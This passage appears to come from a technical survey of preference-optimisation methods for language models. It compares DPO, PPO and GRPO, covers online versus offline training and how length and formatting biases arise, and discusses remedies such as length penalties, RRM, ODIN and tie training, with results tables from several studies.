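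| The policies are too small | Train policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

Training on the pairs saved from an online run, in their original order, reproduced that run. Shuffling the pairs slightly did little harm, but heavier shuffling made the results much worse. The policy therefore seemed to learn best from pairs that resembled what it would write at that point in training. Offline training also worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy.

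These results do not contradict the coverage theory, which describes how well the final policy's reward fits the data but not how training reaches that policy. Early in the shuffled run, the policy trained on responses it would almost never have generated then. The data covered the right responses, but the policy could not learn well from them. With the imitation loss, training on the shuffled data did match online performance, so how much order matters depends on the loss.

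### How often to refresh the responses

Lanchantin and colleagues measured how recent the responses need to be by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and on open-ended instructions. Their offline DPO used responses generated by the starting policy and scored by the same checker or reward model as in online training. Comparing the two therefore isolates the effect of the responses' age better than comparing online training with DPO on a public dataset would.

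For mathematics, a program checked each final answer. Each DPO pair contained one correct response and one incorrect response, chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests.

| Method | Steps between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
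| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

All the refreshed versions beat offline DPO by at least 3.5 points on Math500 and 2.4 on NuminaMath. The ranking on AMC23 is much less certain because the scores have standard errors of 4 to 7 points. Refreshing every 100 steps was about as good as refreshing at every step.

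The prompts for open-ended instructions came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the responses, and DPO used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the final models. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-corrected win rates, and the last two columns are Arena-Hard scores.

| Method | Steps between refreshes | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
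|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

With either judge, online DPO's AlpacaEval scores were more than 50% higher than offline DPO's. GRPO scored lower than online DPO on AlpacaEval but had the highest Arena-Hard score when GPT-4o was the judge. In these experiments, the choice between DPO and GRPO mattered much less than whether the responses were fresh.

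Offline DPO may have had an extra disadvantage on open-ended instructions. Training ran for 1,500 steps on only 1,000 prompts, or about 47 passes through them. The online policy generated new responses on each pass, while the offline policy presumably trained on the same ones again. Choosing the best checkpoint would have limited the harm from this repetition.

The safe refresh interval also depends on the task. On open-ended instructions, refreshing every 100 steps was too unstable with the settings used. DPO training sometimes diverged suddenly, and Lanchantin and colleagues reduced this by changing an optimiser setting that limits update size when gradients are small. In mathematics, the policy's next-token choices became much less varied in every online and semi-online run, and adding a reward for variety did not reliably prevent this.

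### Training on checked answers and reward-model scores

Lanchantin and colleagues also tested whether gains on one kind of task carried over to the other. They used online DPO throughout, with GPT-4o as the Arena-Hard judge.

| Training | Math500 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 34.9 |
| Open-ended instructions only | 35.0 | 50.4 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 57.1 |
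| Instructions, then mathematics | 54.7 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then instructions | 33.3 | 61.2 |

Training only on open-ended instructions reduced mathematical accuracy by more than 12 points. Fresh responses did not prevent this, because the reward model scored only answers to WildChat prompts and no checker tested the policy's mathematics. Training on both tasks preserved nearly all the gain in mathematics and led to a higher Arena-Hard score than training on instructions alone. The researchers suggest the score was higher because Arena-Hard includes mathematics and programming questions.

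### A theory of repeated feedback

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) analyses a simple form of online training. In each round, the current policy writes responses, people compare them, and the learner fits a reward to all the comparisons so far. The next policy is the optimum of the shared objective for that reward. The method is "greedy" because it includes no step for exploring responses whose reward is uncertain.

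Kang measures how much true reward is lost by always taking the response that the learned reward ranks highest. This expected loss falls exponentially, so its total over all rounds stays below a fixed limit however long training continues. For example, if the loss were 1 in the first round and halved in each later round, the total would never exceed 2. The result also holds for online DPO under exact optimisation.

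The method can learn without deliberate exploration because the penalty keeps every policy close to the reference. If rewards lie between −B and B, every response keeps at least e^(−2B/β) times its reference probability, so the policy continues to sample responses that could correct a mistake.

An earlier analysis found that the total loss grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, using a stricter measure that compares the whole policy with the optimal one. A learner can identify the best response well before it learns the right probability for every other response.

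Kang proves that the expected loss from offline training, like that from online training, falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, provided the responses come from the reference policy. The theory therefore does not show that online training is better. Under Kang's result, reaching a loss of 0.01% takes about twice as many comparisons as reaching 1%, whereas the earlier theory for the whole policy implied 100 times as many.

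Both results require the best response to be better than every alternative by some minimum amount. Real answers often have equally good rewordings, so this condition rarely holds exactly. The theory also assumes that people judge the new responses in every round. In ordinary PPO, a fixed reward model scores them instead, so a mistake in that model can persist no matter how many responses the policy generates.

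### Keeping a strict output format

Fresh responses can correct mistakes such as the broken output format described earlier, from the September 2026 study *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*. The model turns a request such as "make it warmer" into two coordinates that control a loudspeaker, and it must output only those coordinates, in square brackets. The reward came from about 90,000 user choices, and GRPO gave −1 to any output in the wrong format.

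The table shows the percentage of correctly formatted outputs on a kind of request that was absent from training.

| β | DPO, 0.5 billion | DPO, 1.5 billion | GRPO, 0.5 billion | GRPO, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 10% | 94% | 100% |

Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used the correct format every time when given a detailed prompt, so DPO damaged an ability the model already had. Raising β did not reliably fix this, since the larger model's success rate fell from 69% to 10% as β rose from 0.5 to 1. GRPO's reward might not have protected it from similar damage if the reward had ignored formatting.

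The researchers also tried GRPO first, then applied DPO to the resulting policy's own responses, adding coordinates that users were known to like. In the best case, this raised the larger model's score from 0.52 to 0.60, where 1 is the best possible setting for each request. But across ten combinations of model size and number of GRPO samples, the DPO stage raised the average score in four and lowered it in six. The best configuration averaged 0.58 when repeated with four random seeds.

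### Whether fresh responses correct or amplify a bias

Fresh responses can remove correlations that arise when different models write the chosen and rejected responses, such as those involving formatting habits in Curci and colleagues' data. In online DPO, the same policy writes both responses, so neither has habits that would mark it as a better model's work.

However, fresh responses do not remove bias in the labels. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested evaluators on pairs of responses that were identical except for one formatting feature. An unbiased evaluator should choose each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with a list 76% of the time and the one with emojis 87% of the time. In existing preference data, people also favoured bold text and lists, though less strongly than GPT-4.

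In online training, the effect of such a bias changes with the policy. Suppose the policy writes pairs of equally good answers, and the labeller chooses the one with bold text 89.5% of the time when only one has it. The last column shows the share of chosen answers with bold text minus the share of rejected answers with bold text. This difference is the feature's entry in μ in the log-linear theory.

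| Policy's answers with bold text | Pairs in which only one answer has it | Lead of bold text among chosen answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.02 |
| 20% | 32% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.40 |
| 90% | 18% | 0.14 |

If 20% of the policy's answers contain bold text at the start, offline DPO trains throughout on pairs in which bold text has a lead of 0.25. In online DPO, the lead rises as bold text spreads, peaks when half the answers contain it, and then falls but still favours bold text.

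Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of amplification in reward models. They removed all training pairs containing bold text or lists, then added a few that favoured one of these features. Biased pairs equal to 0.7% of the dataset raised the reward model's preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%, and for lists from 51% to 77.5%.

In one experiment, a Llama-3-8B policy was trained using reward models biased towards bold text and lists. Offline DPO used 60,000 prompts at once, while iterative DPO used them in three rounds of 20,000, with the same total number of calls to the reward model. After one round, iterative DPO produced bold text and lists about as often as offline DPO did after all 60,000 prompts. Further rounds increased both features, and PPO also produced more of both than offline DPO did.

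Fresh responses may not explain the whole difference. Iterative DPO replaced its reference policy after each round, which let the policy move further from the starting model. If each round reached its optimum for the same reward, three rounds would have the same effect as one round with β divided by three. PPO also used a weaker penalty than DPO, with an initial β of 0.01 instead of 0.1. Comparing the policies at the same divergence from the starting model would show whether fresh responses amplify the bias by themselves.

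The other experiments show similar risks. Tang and colleagues found that their preference model became less accurate during online training as the policy's responses moved away from the preference model's training data. Lanchantin and colleagues saw responses to open-ended prompts grow longer during online and semi-online training, which they attribute to the reward model's bias toward longer responses. They chose checkpoints using a length-adjusted reward, but this did not change what the policy learned.

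In mathematics, a response's length did not affect the answer checker's score. When the researchers kept the reference policy fixed, online DPO's responses sometimes became extremely short, rather than too long, and its accuracy fell. An accurate checker can therefore remove one source of bias, but training can still be unstable.

When a language model judges each new pair, developers can also change its instructions, and Guo and colleagues found that this let them control the feedback. New human labels could correct a reward model that overrates padding, but only if the annotators do not prefer padding themselves.

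## Reducing what either method learns from spurious features

A developer can reduce reliance on spurious features by changing DPO's loss, the reward model or the preference pairs. A new contrastive loss helps only DPO. A better reward model helps PPO and GRPO, and also helps DPO when a reward model labels the pairs. Changing the preference pairs can help both methods, because both learn from them.

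### Correcting for length in the DPO loss

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, subtract a length penalty from the reward in the shared objective:

maximise: expected [r(x, y) − α × |y|] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response, and α is the cost of each one. The steps that led from the original objective to the DPO loss now lead to

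−log σ(margin + α × (|chosen| − |rejected|))

Suppose α = 0.01 and the chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one. The new term is 0.5, so length accounts for part of the preference before training begins. The factor that scales the first update falls from 0.5 to 0.38. If the chosen response is 50 tokens shorter, the factor rises to 0.62 instead. The policy therefore learns more from pairs in which the annotator picked the shorter response.

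The right value of α depends on why length predicts the labels. If annotators value each extra token at 0.01 regardless of content, α = 0.01 removes exactly that bonus. If they ignore length but longer answers tend to be better, the right value is zero, and any penalty makes the policy shorten answers at the expense of content.

Park and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Reddit summaries and on the HH-RLHF dialogues. Chosen responses in these datasets were only 5% to 8% longer than rejected ones on average, yet ordinary DPO produced responses about twice as long as those in the data. With the penalty, lengths stayed much closer to the starting model's. GPT-4 rated the shorter responses about as good as those from ordinary DPO at the same β, even though it tends to rate long answers more highly.

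The penalty's benefit was clearer at equal length. Lowering β lets the policy learn more from the preferences but also makes responses longer. With the penalty, policies trained at a low β produced responses about as short as those from ordinary DPO at β = 0.5, and their win rates were nearly 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries.

The penalty also changed how training progressed. On dialogue at β = 0.1, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of responses in the first tenth of an epoch, and its win rate never improved after that. The penalised run kept improving for two epochs. It finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, responses about half as long, and less than 40% of the divergence from the reference policy.

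However, the penalty did not remove the length bias from the implicit reward. With or without the penalty, length explained 30% to 46% of the implicit reward's variance on the policies' own responses, even though the two had little or no correlation on the training pairs. Some of the correlation on the policies' responses would appear even without a length bias, but a developer who checks the implicit reward only on the preference dataset could miss the bias.

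PPO can optimise the same penalised objective by subtracting α from the reward for each token in the response. But in Singhal and colleagues' experiments, explicit length penalties often stopped PPO's reward from improving.

Length normalisation is another correction to the DPO loss. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02, a 100-token response gains 2 and a 200-token response gains 4, so the longer response gets a larger implicit reward for the same change per token. SimPO avoids this by averaging the log-probability over tokens. *Style-Debiased DPO* describes SamPO as computing the reward from an equal number of tokens drawn from each response.

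Length normalisation corrects how the loss is calculated but doesn't change the preference labels, so if annotators favour long answers, the policy can still learn to write the headings and extra sections that make answers long. Curci and colleagues used a length-normalised loss throughout, and their policies still seemed to learn the formatting habits of particular models.

### Averaging over known contexts

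Some spurious correlations arise because a dataset mixes different settings. In part of HH-RLHF, people asked for help and annotators chose the more helpful response. In another part, people tried to provoke harmful responses and annotators chose the safer one. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, call such a setting a confounder, because it influences both the prompts and the labels. Their method, Causal DPO, aims to learn an adjusted preference:

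P(A preferred to B) = Σ p(u) × P(A preferred to B in setting u)

The sum runs over all settings u, and p(u) is the weight of each one. Suppose a detailed answer about medication wins 80% of comparisons in the helpfulness setting and 30% in the safety setting, and 90% of questions about medication come from the safety setting. In the raw data, the detailed answer wins 35% of the time. With equal weights, its adjusted win rate is 55%, so the preference reverses.

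The published algorithm does not compute this figure. It inserts each setting into the prompt in turn and averages the DPO loss over the results, keeping the original label each time, so a comparison from the safety setting also counts as evidence about the helpfulness setting. In the example, the best-fitting prediction is 35% in both settings, the same as in the raw data. Le and colleagues report better results than ordinary DPO, but the improvement may come from something else, such as making the policy less sensitive to the inserted text.

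Even a correct adjustment works only if the developer has recorded every setting that affects both prompts and labels, and it leaves in place any bias that annotators have in every setting, such as a taste for padding. The computation needed for training also grows with the number of settings. It doubles for HH-RLHF and would be 18 times as high for a dataset drawn from 18 Reddit communities, so Le and colleagues sample a few communities at a time. They developed the method for DPO, but the same adjustment could apply to the preferences that train a reward model.

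### Training a less biased reward model

ODIN, a method from 2024, trains a reward model with two outputs that add up to the reward. Training encourages one output to correlate with length and discourages that correlation in the other, which represents quality. The policy can then optimise the quality output alone. As with the length penalty, the developer must specify the spurious feature in advance.

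Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, try to remove many features at once by using responses to other prompts. They assume that a spurious feature such as bold text depends only on the responses, whereas quality also depends on the prompt. For each original pair, they create two kinds of new pair:

- Eight pairs set a response to the prompt against a response to some other prompt. The response that belongs to the prompt wins.
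- Six pairs set two responses to other prompts against each other. These are ties, with a target probability of 50%.

Suppose 70% of chosen responses and 40% of rejected ones contain bold text, so bold text has a lead of 0.3 in the original pairs. In the first kind of new pair, the winner and the loser are each equally likely to be an originally chosen or an originally rejected response, so each contains bold text 55% of the time. Across one original pair and eight new ones, the average lead falls from 0.3 to about 0.03.

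Most of the new pairs are easy because one response is plainly off-topic. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This filter favours pairs on which a spurious feature misled the model. The chosen response was longer in about 60% of the original pairs, but in the final data chosen responses were slightly shorter than rejected ones on average.

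Liu and colleagues argue that training on these pairs removes the influence of features that do not depend on the prompt. But a flexible network could fit all the new pairs and still keep a shortcut. It could pick the on-topic response when there is only one, predict a tie when there is none, and choose the bold one when both are on-topic. The method also cannot target sycophancy, because whether a response agrees with the user depends on what the user wrote.

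To test the effect on a policy, they had Gemma-2-9B write five responses to each prompt, scored them with each reward model, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The table shows the results on AlpacaEval 2 and on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations.

| Reward model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
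| Ordinary | 7.27 | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 8.39 | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 8.31 | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 8.44 | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |

Both remedies made responses much shorter and raised the length-corrected win rate, by about 15 points for ODIN and 19 for RRM. Without the length correction, ODIN's policy won less often than the ordinary policy, but RRM's won slightly more often even though its responses were shorter. Removing the tied pairs from RRM made little difference, so most of its benefit came from the other pairs.

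RRM also raised the reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 80.6% to 84.2%, but accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that spurious features matter less in mathematics and code, where checking answers directly could replace the reward model.

When reward models chose the best of 64 responses, RRM raised the length-corrected win rate from 40.5% to 62.8%. Choosing the best of 64 limits divergence from the starting policy to about 3.2, far less than a long PPO run can reach. The experiments did not include PPO, so they do not show whether RRM holds up under a more extensive search.

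A later method, Crome, from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), generates new answers instead of reusing old ones. It uses a causal graph to guide how it generates and labels these answers. In the graph, an answer's true quality depends on the question and the answer's causal attributes, but not on its spurious ones.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues leave the loss unchanged and add ties to the training data. Tie training has three steps.

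1. Find or write two responses to the same prompt that are equally good but differ in other ways.
2. Pick one of them at random and label it as chosen.
3. Mix these pairs with the ordinary ones and train as usual.

The two answers about Canberra are a suitable tie. If the short answer always won, the policy would learn to favour short answers. With random labels, each answer wins half the time, so the ties add nothing to the average difference between chosen and rejected responses.

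Random labels still affect training because the logistic loss rises more for a confident mistake than it falls for an equally confident correct prediction. The table shows the loss on the Canberra pair when the model favours the long answer by a given margin.

| Margin for the long answer | Loss if "long" wins | Loss if "short" wins | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.81 |
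| 2 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 1.13 |

Training pushes the margin between the two answers towards zero, where the average loss is lowest. The answers have the same content, so in the log-linear theory only the weights on spurious features can produce a margin between them. Training therefore shrinks those weights, and stops doing so once the margin is zero.

The theory also gives a limit on how much spurious weight remains. Let a be the share of ordinary pairs in the training data. Let R be the average squared spurious difference within ties, divided by the same quantity for ordinary pairs. If spurious features are uncorrelated with one another and vary equally, then

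remaining share of spurious weight ≤ a / (a + (1 − a) × R)

With 75% ordinary pairs and R = 5, the limit is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 5), or 37.5%. If the ties differed no more than ordinary pairs (R = 1), the limit would be 75%. A developer can therefore use fewer ties if the two responses in each tie differ more.

In the earlier example with two features, ordinary training gave content a weight of 0.093 and length a weight of 0.053. Adding these ties cuts the length weight to 0.017, or 31% of its earlier value, and raises the content weight to 0.112. The content weight rises because length no longer accounts for part of content's effect. In the version where the policy had learned to avoid length, the same ties weaken that tendency by the same proportion.

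For the hotel task, Moya and colleagues chose pairs of hotels with nearly equal utility. They gave one hotel the best possible irrelevant attributes, such as a large lobby and a recent renovation, and the other the worst. These "informative" ties made up 30% of the training data. In a second version, the irrelevant attributes followed the small remaining difference in utility, so the contrast was weaker.

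| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |
| With less informative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |

Training on informative ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from 64% to 87% without reducing it on familiar data. The extra pairs the ties added are unlikely to explain this gain on their own, because the weaker ties added just as many pairs and helped less. In the earlier neural-network experiment, adding more ordinary pairs did not help at all.

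The model probably still relied somewhat on the irrelevant attributes, since its accuracy fell from 92% to 83% when their correlation with quality disappeared. For a model with a small bias, removing the correlation can be a harder test than reversing it. When the correlation is reversed, two hotels of nearly equal quality also have nearly equal irrelevant attributes, so a small bias rarely changes the choice. When there is no correlation, those attributes can differ greatly and decide a close comparison.

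In a separate set of runs, when ties made up just 10% of the data, accuracy under the reversed correlation rose from 64% to 75%. With 50% ties, it reached 86%.

### Finding pairs of equal quality

The method requires someone to recognise when two responses are equally good. In an online discussion of it, the researchers suggested letting annotators declare a tie, or asking a language model to change a response in many ways without changing its quality and then having annotators check the result. Nobody needs to list the spurious features first, because the responses in a varied set of ties will differ in many of them. The hotel experiment shows that the two responses do not have to be exactly equal in quality.

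Results on ordinary tasks are less encouraging. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that adding ties to plain DPO made translation and summarisation worse and kept the policy closer to the reference. They avoided this loss in performance by replacing the Bradley–Terry model with models that give ties their own probability. They note that developers commonly discard ties, so the data may often be available already.

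One possible reason for the difference is that the supposed ties in ordinary data differ in content. If annotators call pairs equal even though their content differs as much as in ordinary pairs, the content weight in the two-feature example falls to 0.082 instead of rising to 0.112, because the model also learns from the random labels to ignore content.

If a judge is consistently biased, training on its ties passes that bias to the model. Suppose the judge rates 100 extra words as highly as one extra fact. It will then call a tie between an answer and one that is 100 words shorter but has one more fact, and training on that pair teaches the model to make the same trade-off.

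A commenter proposed a partial solution of using careful judgments to find ties and quick ones for the ordinary labels. The researchers agreed that this would reduce reliance on features that fool only the quick judge. They also accepted that tie training cannot make the model better than the careful judge. Tie training mainly addresses what a model learns from accurate labels and helps much less with inaccurate ones.

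Another option is to inspect each near-tie and label the slightly better response as chosen. The researchers replied that this takes more work, and that length or style is most likely to sway a judge when the real difference is small. A developer could also collect pairs in which the better response has less of a spurious feature. Each of these pairs has more effect, but the developer has to know which feature is spurious, and too many such pairs would make the model avoid it.

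### Choosing the most useful ties

A tie teaches the model nothing if the model already gives both responses the same reward. Moya and colleagues, who introduced Selective Tie Learning in an October 2026 paper, use this fact to get more benefit from fewer ties. They first train a model on the ordinary pairs, then calculate its implicit reward margin on each candidate tie. They keep the ties with the largest margins, whichever response the model favours, and train a new model on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

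A tie's push is proportional to tanh(m/2), which rises from 0 towards 1 as the margin m grows. Its value is 0.05 at a margin of 0.1 and 0.91 at a margin of 3, so a tie with the larger margin pushes about 18 times as hard if the responses differ in their features by the same amount in both ties. The direction of the push also matters, because training on some ties can increase reliance on spurious features. A more exact score accounts for direction, but computing it requires each tie's gradient and an estimate of the loss's curvature, while computing the margin requires only the probabilities of the two responses.

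The researchers tested the method on a new version of the hotel task and on an emoji task, again with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In the emoji task, the safer of two responses was always better, and it usually contained more emojis than the other in training but fewer in the test. The ties paired a safe response with a copy of it without emojis.

| Task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins |
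|---|---|---|
| Hotels, correlation reversed | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis, correlation reversed | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. Selecting by margin did about as well as selecting by the more exact score on hotels, and better on emojis.

The rule could backfire on ordinary data, where annotators would wrongly call some pairs equal. A large margin may mean that the model has detected a real difference in quality, so the rule would tend to select those mislabeled pairs. In these experiments, the researchers built the ties by changing only features they knew to be irrelevant. They say that constructing reliable ties for natural data and deciding how many to use remain open problems.

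### Cancelling a bias with inverted labels

Some datasets already contain many mislabeled ties. *Style-Debiased DPO* (September 2026) deals with models that have just learned new facts from documents. Each chosen response is a reference answer, and each rejected response comes from the model. In about two thirds of the pairs, the model's answer was factually correct and differed from the reference only in style. Ordinary DPO makes these answers less likely even though they are correct.

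The method uses a language model to judge whether each rejected response agrees with the reference answer. If it does not, training proceeds as usual. If it does, the method swaps the labels, so the model's own answer becomes the chosen one. It gives each swapped pair a weight of

w = p / (1 − p)

where p is the share of pairs with a real factual difference. Suppose two pairs in five differ in facts and the other three differ only in style. Then p = 0.4 and w = 2/3. The two factual pairs push towards the reference answers' style with a total strength of 2, and the three swapped pairs push away from it with a strength of 3 × 2/3, which is also 2. The style effects cancel and the factual signal remains.

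Inverting the labels on the style-only pairs directly cancels the average style difference. Dropping those pairs would leave a difference, because the factual pairs also differ in style. Tie training would label the style-only pairs at random, which would leave the style difference in the factual pairs uncorrected but discourage the model from relying on it.

The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if every pair has the same style difference. In the log-linear theory, it also doesn't remove the second channel, through which a feature with no average difference can still gain weight because it correlates with content. In practice, the method needed further changes, which included a penalty that keeps correct answers at least as likely as under the reference policy. Another change was to leave the end marker out of the loss, because otherwise the model fell into endless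 repetition.

On QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about long stories, the new method improved accuracy, while ordinary DPO with the same reference answers did not. On AToKE, which tests facts that change over time, the new method reached 98.2% accuracy. These tests measure factual recall, so they do not show whether inverted labels would reduce length bias or sycophancy in open-ended conversation, where there is no reference answer to separate content from style.

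### Ties in a reward model for PPO

None of these studies trained a reward model on ties and then optimised a policy against it with PPO. The closest test is the five-item experiment that Moya and colleagues ran with a linear reward model. When a quarter of the comparisons were ties, the weight on the spurious feature moved towards zero. But with only five items, the policy could not search for unusual responses as PPO does. In the later study, selected ties helped a small neural reward model more than random ones did. RRM includes ties when training a full-size reward model, but they contributed little, perhaps because both responses in each tie were off-topic.

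Training a reward model on ties will probably help somewhat, because reward models and DPO use the same loss on preference pairs. The benefit may not extend to responses unlike those in the ties. For example, ties between answers of 100 and 200 words do not train the reward model to score an 800-word answer, which PPO might eventually produce.

PPO would also magnify any remaining bias. In the earlier example, where the reward model scored the longer of two equally good answers 0.5 too high, ties might reduce the error to 37.5% of that, or about 0.19. At β = 0.05, the ideal policy would then multiply the odds of the longer answer by about 43 instead of 22,000, but it would still give the longer answer 98% of the time.

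## Judging head-to-head results and choosing a method

Published comparisons disagree about whether DPO or PPO is better. Each compares two complete training runs, and the reward model, preference data, tuning and judge can all affect which run wins. A reader should check all four before crediting the algorithm for the result.

### The first comparison, in 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks when they introduced it.

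In the first experiment, GPT-2-large continued film reviews. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs and served as the true reward, which was highest for positive text. The researchers varied the penalty for diverging from the reference policy and plotted reward against divergence. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward, so a weak reward model cannot explain the result. Since the two methods share an ideal policy, PPO must not have reached it.

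The second task was summarising Reddit posts, and both methods started from the same fine-tuned GPT-J model. GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. DPO won 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57% when each model always picked its most probable next token. With more random sampling, PPO's win rate could fall to the original GPT-J's, while DPO's fell much less. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% and PPO 26%.

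The researchers also compared the two models' summaries directly, and the winner depended on the judge.

| Judge | Share preferring DPO's summary to PPO's |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked which summary is better | 47% |
| GPT-4, also asked which is more concise | 54% |
| People | 58% |

With the simpler question, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The researchers used the second question for their main results because its win rates were closer to those from human judges.

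The third task, dialogue, did not really test PPO. The researchers tried a public PPO model but found no prompt or sampling setting that made it better than the base Pythia-2.8B model. They used the best of 128 sampled responses as a stand-in for PPO, and DPO did about as well as this stand-in or better.

PPO could probably have done better on summaries too. Huang and colleagues' best PPO policy later won nearly 80% of comparisons on the same task, though with a different model and judge.

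### Tuned PPO on dialogue, safety and code

In 2024, Xu and colleagues reported the opposite ranking after tuning PPO carefully. They first trained Llama 2 7B on the HH-RLHF dialogues. They scored the results with a reward model not used in training and used GPT-4 to compare the responses directly.

| Method | Evaluation reward | GPT-4's verdict on PPO against this method |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 0.532 | 58% wins, 29% ties, 13% losses |
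| DPO | 0.611 | 42% wins, 28% ties, 30% losses |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 36% wins, 36% ties, 28% losses |
| PPO | 0.718 | – |

Iterative DPO closed nearly two thirds of the reward gap between DPO and PPO. It trained on new responses labelled by a learned reward model. Much of PPO's advantage may therefore come from using new responses and an explicit reward model. The remaining gap could come from the algorithm, the extra tuning that PPO received, or both.

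On SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, DPO's results depended heavily on how the researchers prepared the model and the data. Separate evaluation models produced the scores below.

| Training | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO from a general fine-tuned model | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after fine-tuning on safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| DPO, removing pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8% |
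| DPO, removing pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO from a general fine-tuned model | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO after fine-tuning on safe responses | 4.47 | 99.6% |

The main benchmark lists only the DPO version trained without pairs of two safe responses, which scored −2.86 for helpfulness. Annotators had ranked the responses in those pairs by helpfulness, so removing the pairs took away much of what DPO could learn about it. Even compared with the DPO version that scored best for helpfulness, PPO was both more helpful and safer after the same fine-tuning.

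For programming problems, the researchers used test cases as the reward, which removes the reward model as a source of error. The table shows how many APPS problems Code Llama 34B solved in at least one of five attempts. Each PPO row adds a change to the row above.

| Training | Introductory problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 3.7% |
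| PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| Normalised advantages | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| Larger batches | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| Slowly updated reference policy | 44.4% | 9.1% |

Untuned PPO did far worse than both iterative DPO and the starting model, but tuned PPO beat both. With the 7-billion-parameter model, however, even tuned PPO did no better than the starting model. The last tuning change lets the reference policy gradually follow the trained one, which also loosens the divergence penalty.

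On CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems, PPO solved 22.4% and the starting model solved 15.2%. Ordinary DPO solved none and wrote meaningless fragments of code. Contrastive training can cause this kind of collapse, so the DPO score is more a warning about that run than a measure of how good DPO can be.

Iterative DPO had another disadvantage on APPS. When the model produced no correct program, the researchers took the chosen response from the dataset and the rejected one from the model, so the policy could learn to tell the two sources apart instead of how to write correct code. When Lanchantin and colleagues later took both responses from the current policy, online DPO matched GRPO in mathematics.

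### Varying the data, algorithm, reward model and prompts

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, with both methods on each of five preference datasets. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs as DPO and took PPO's prompts from the same dataset. They then evaluated the resulting models on eleven benchmarks. The last three columns show PPO's score minus DPO's.

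| Preference data | DPO average | PPO average | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |

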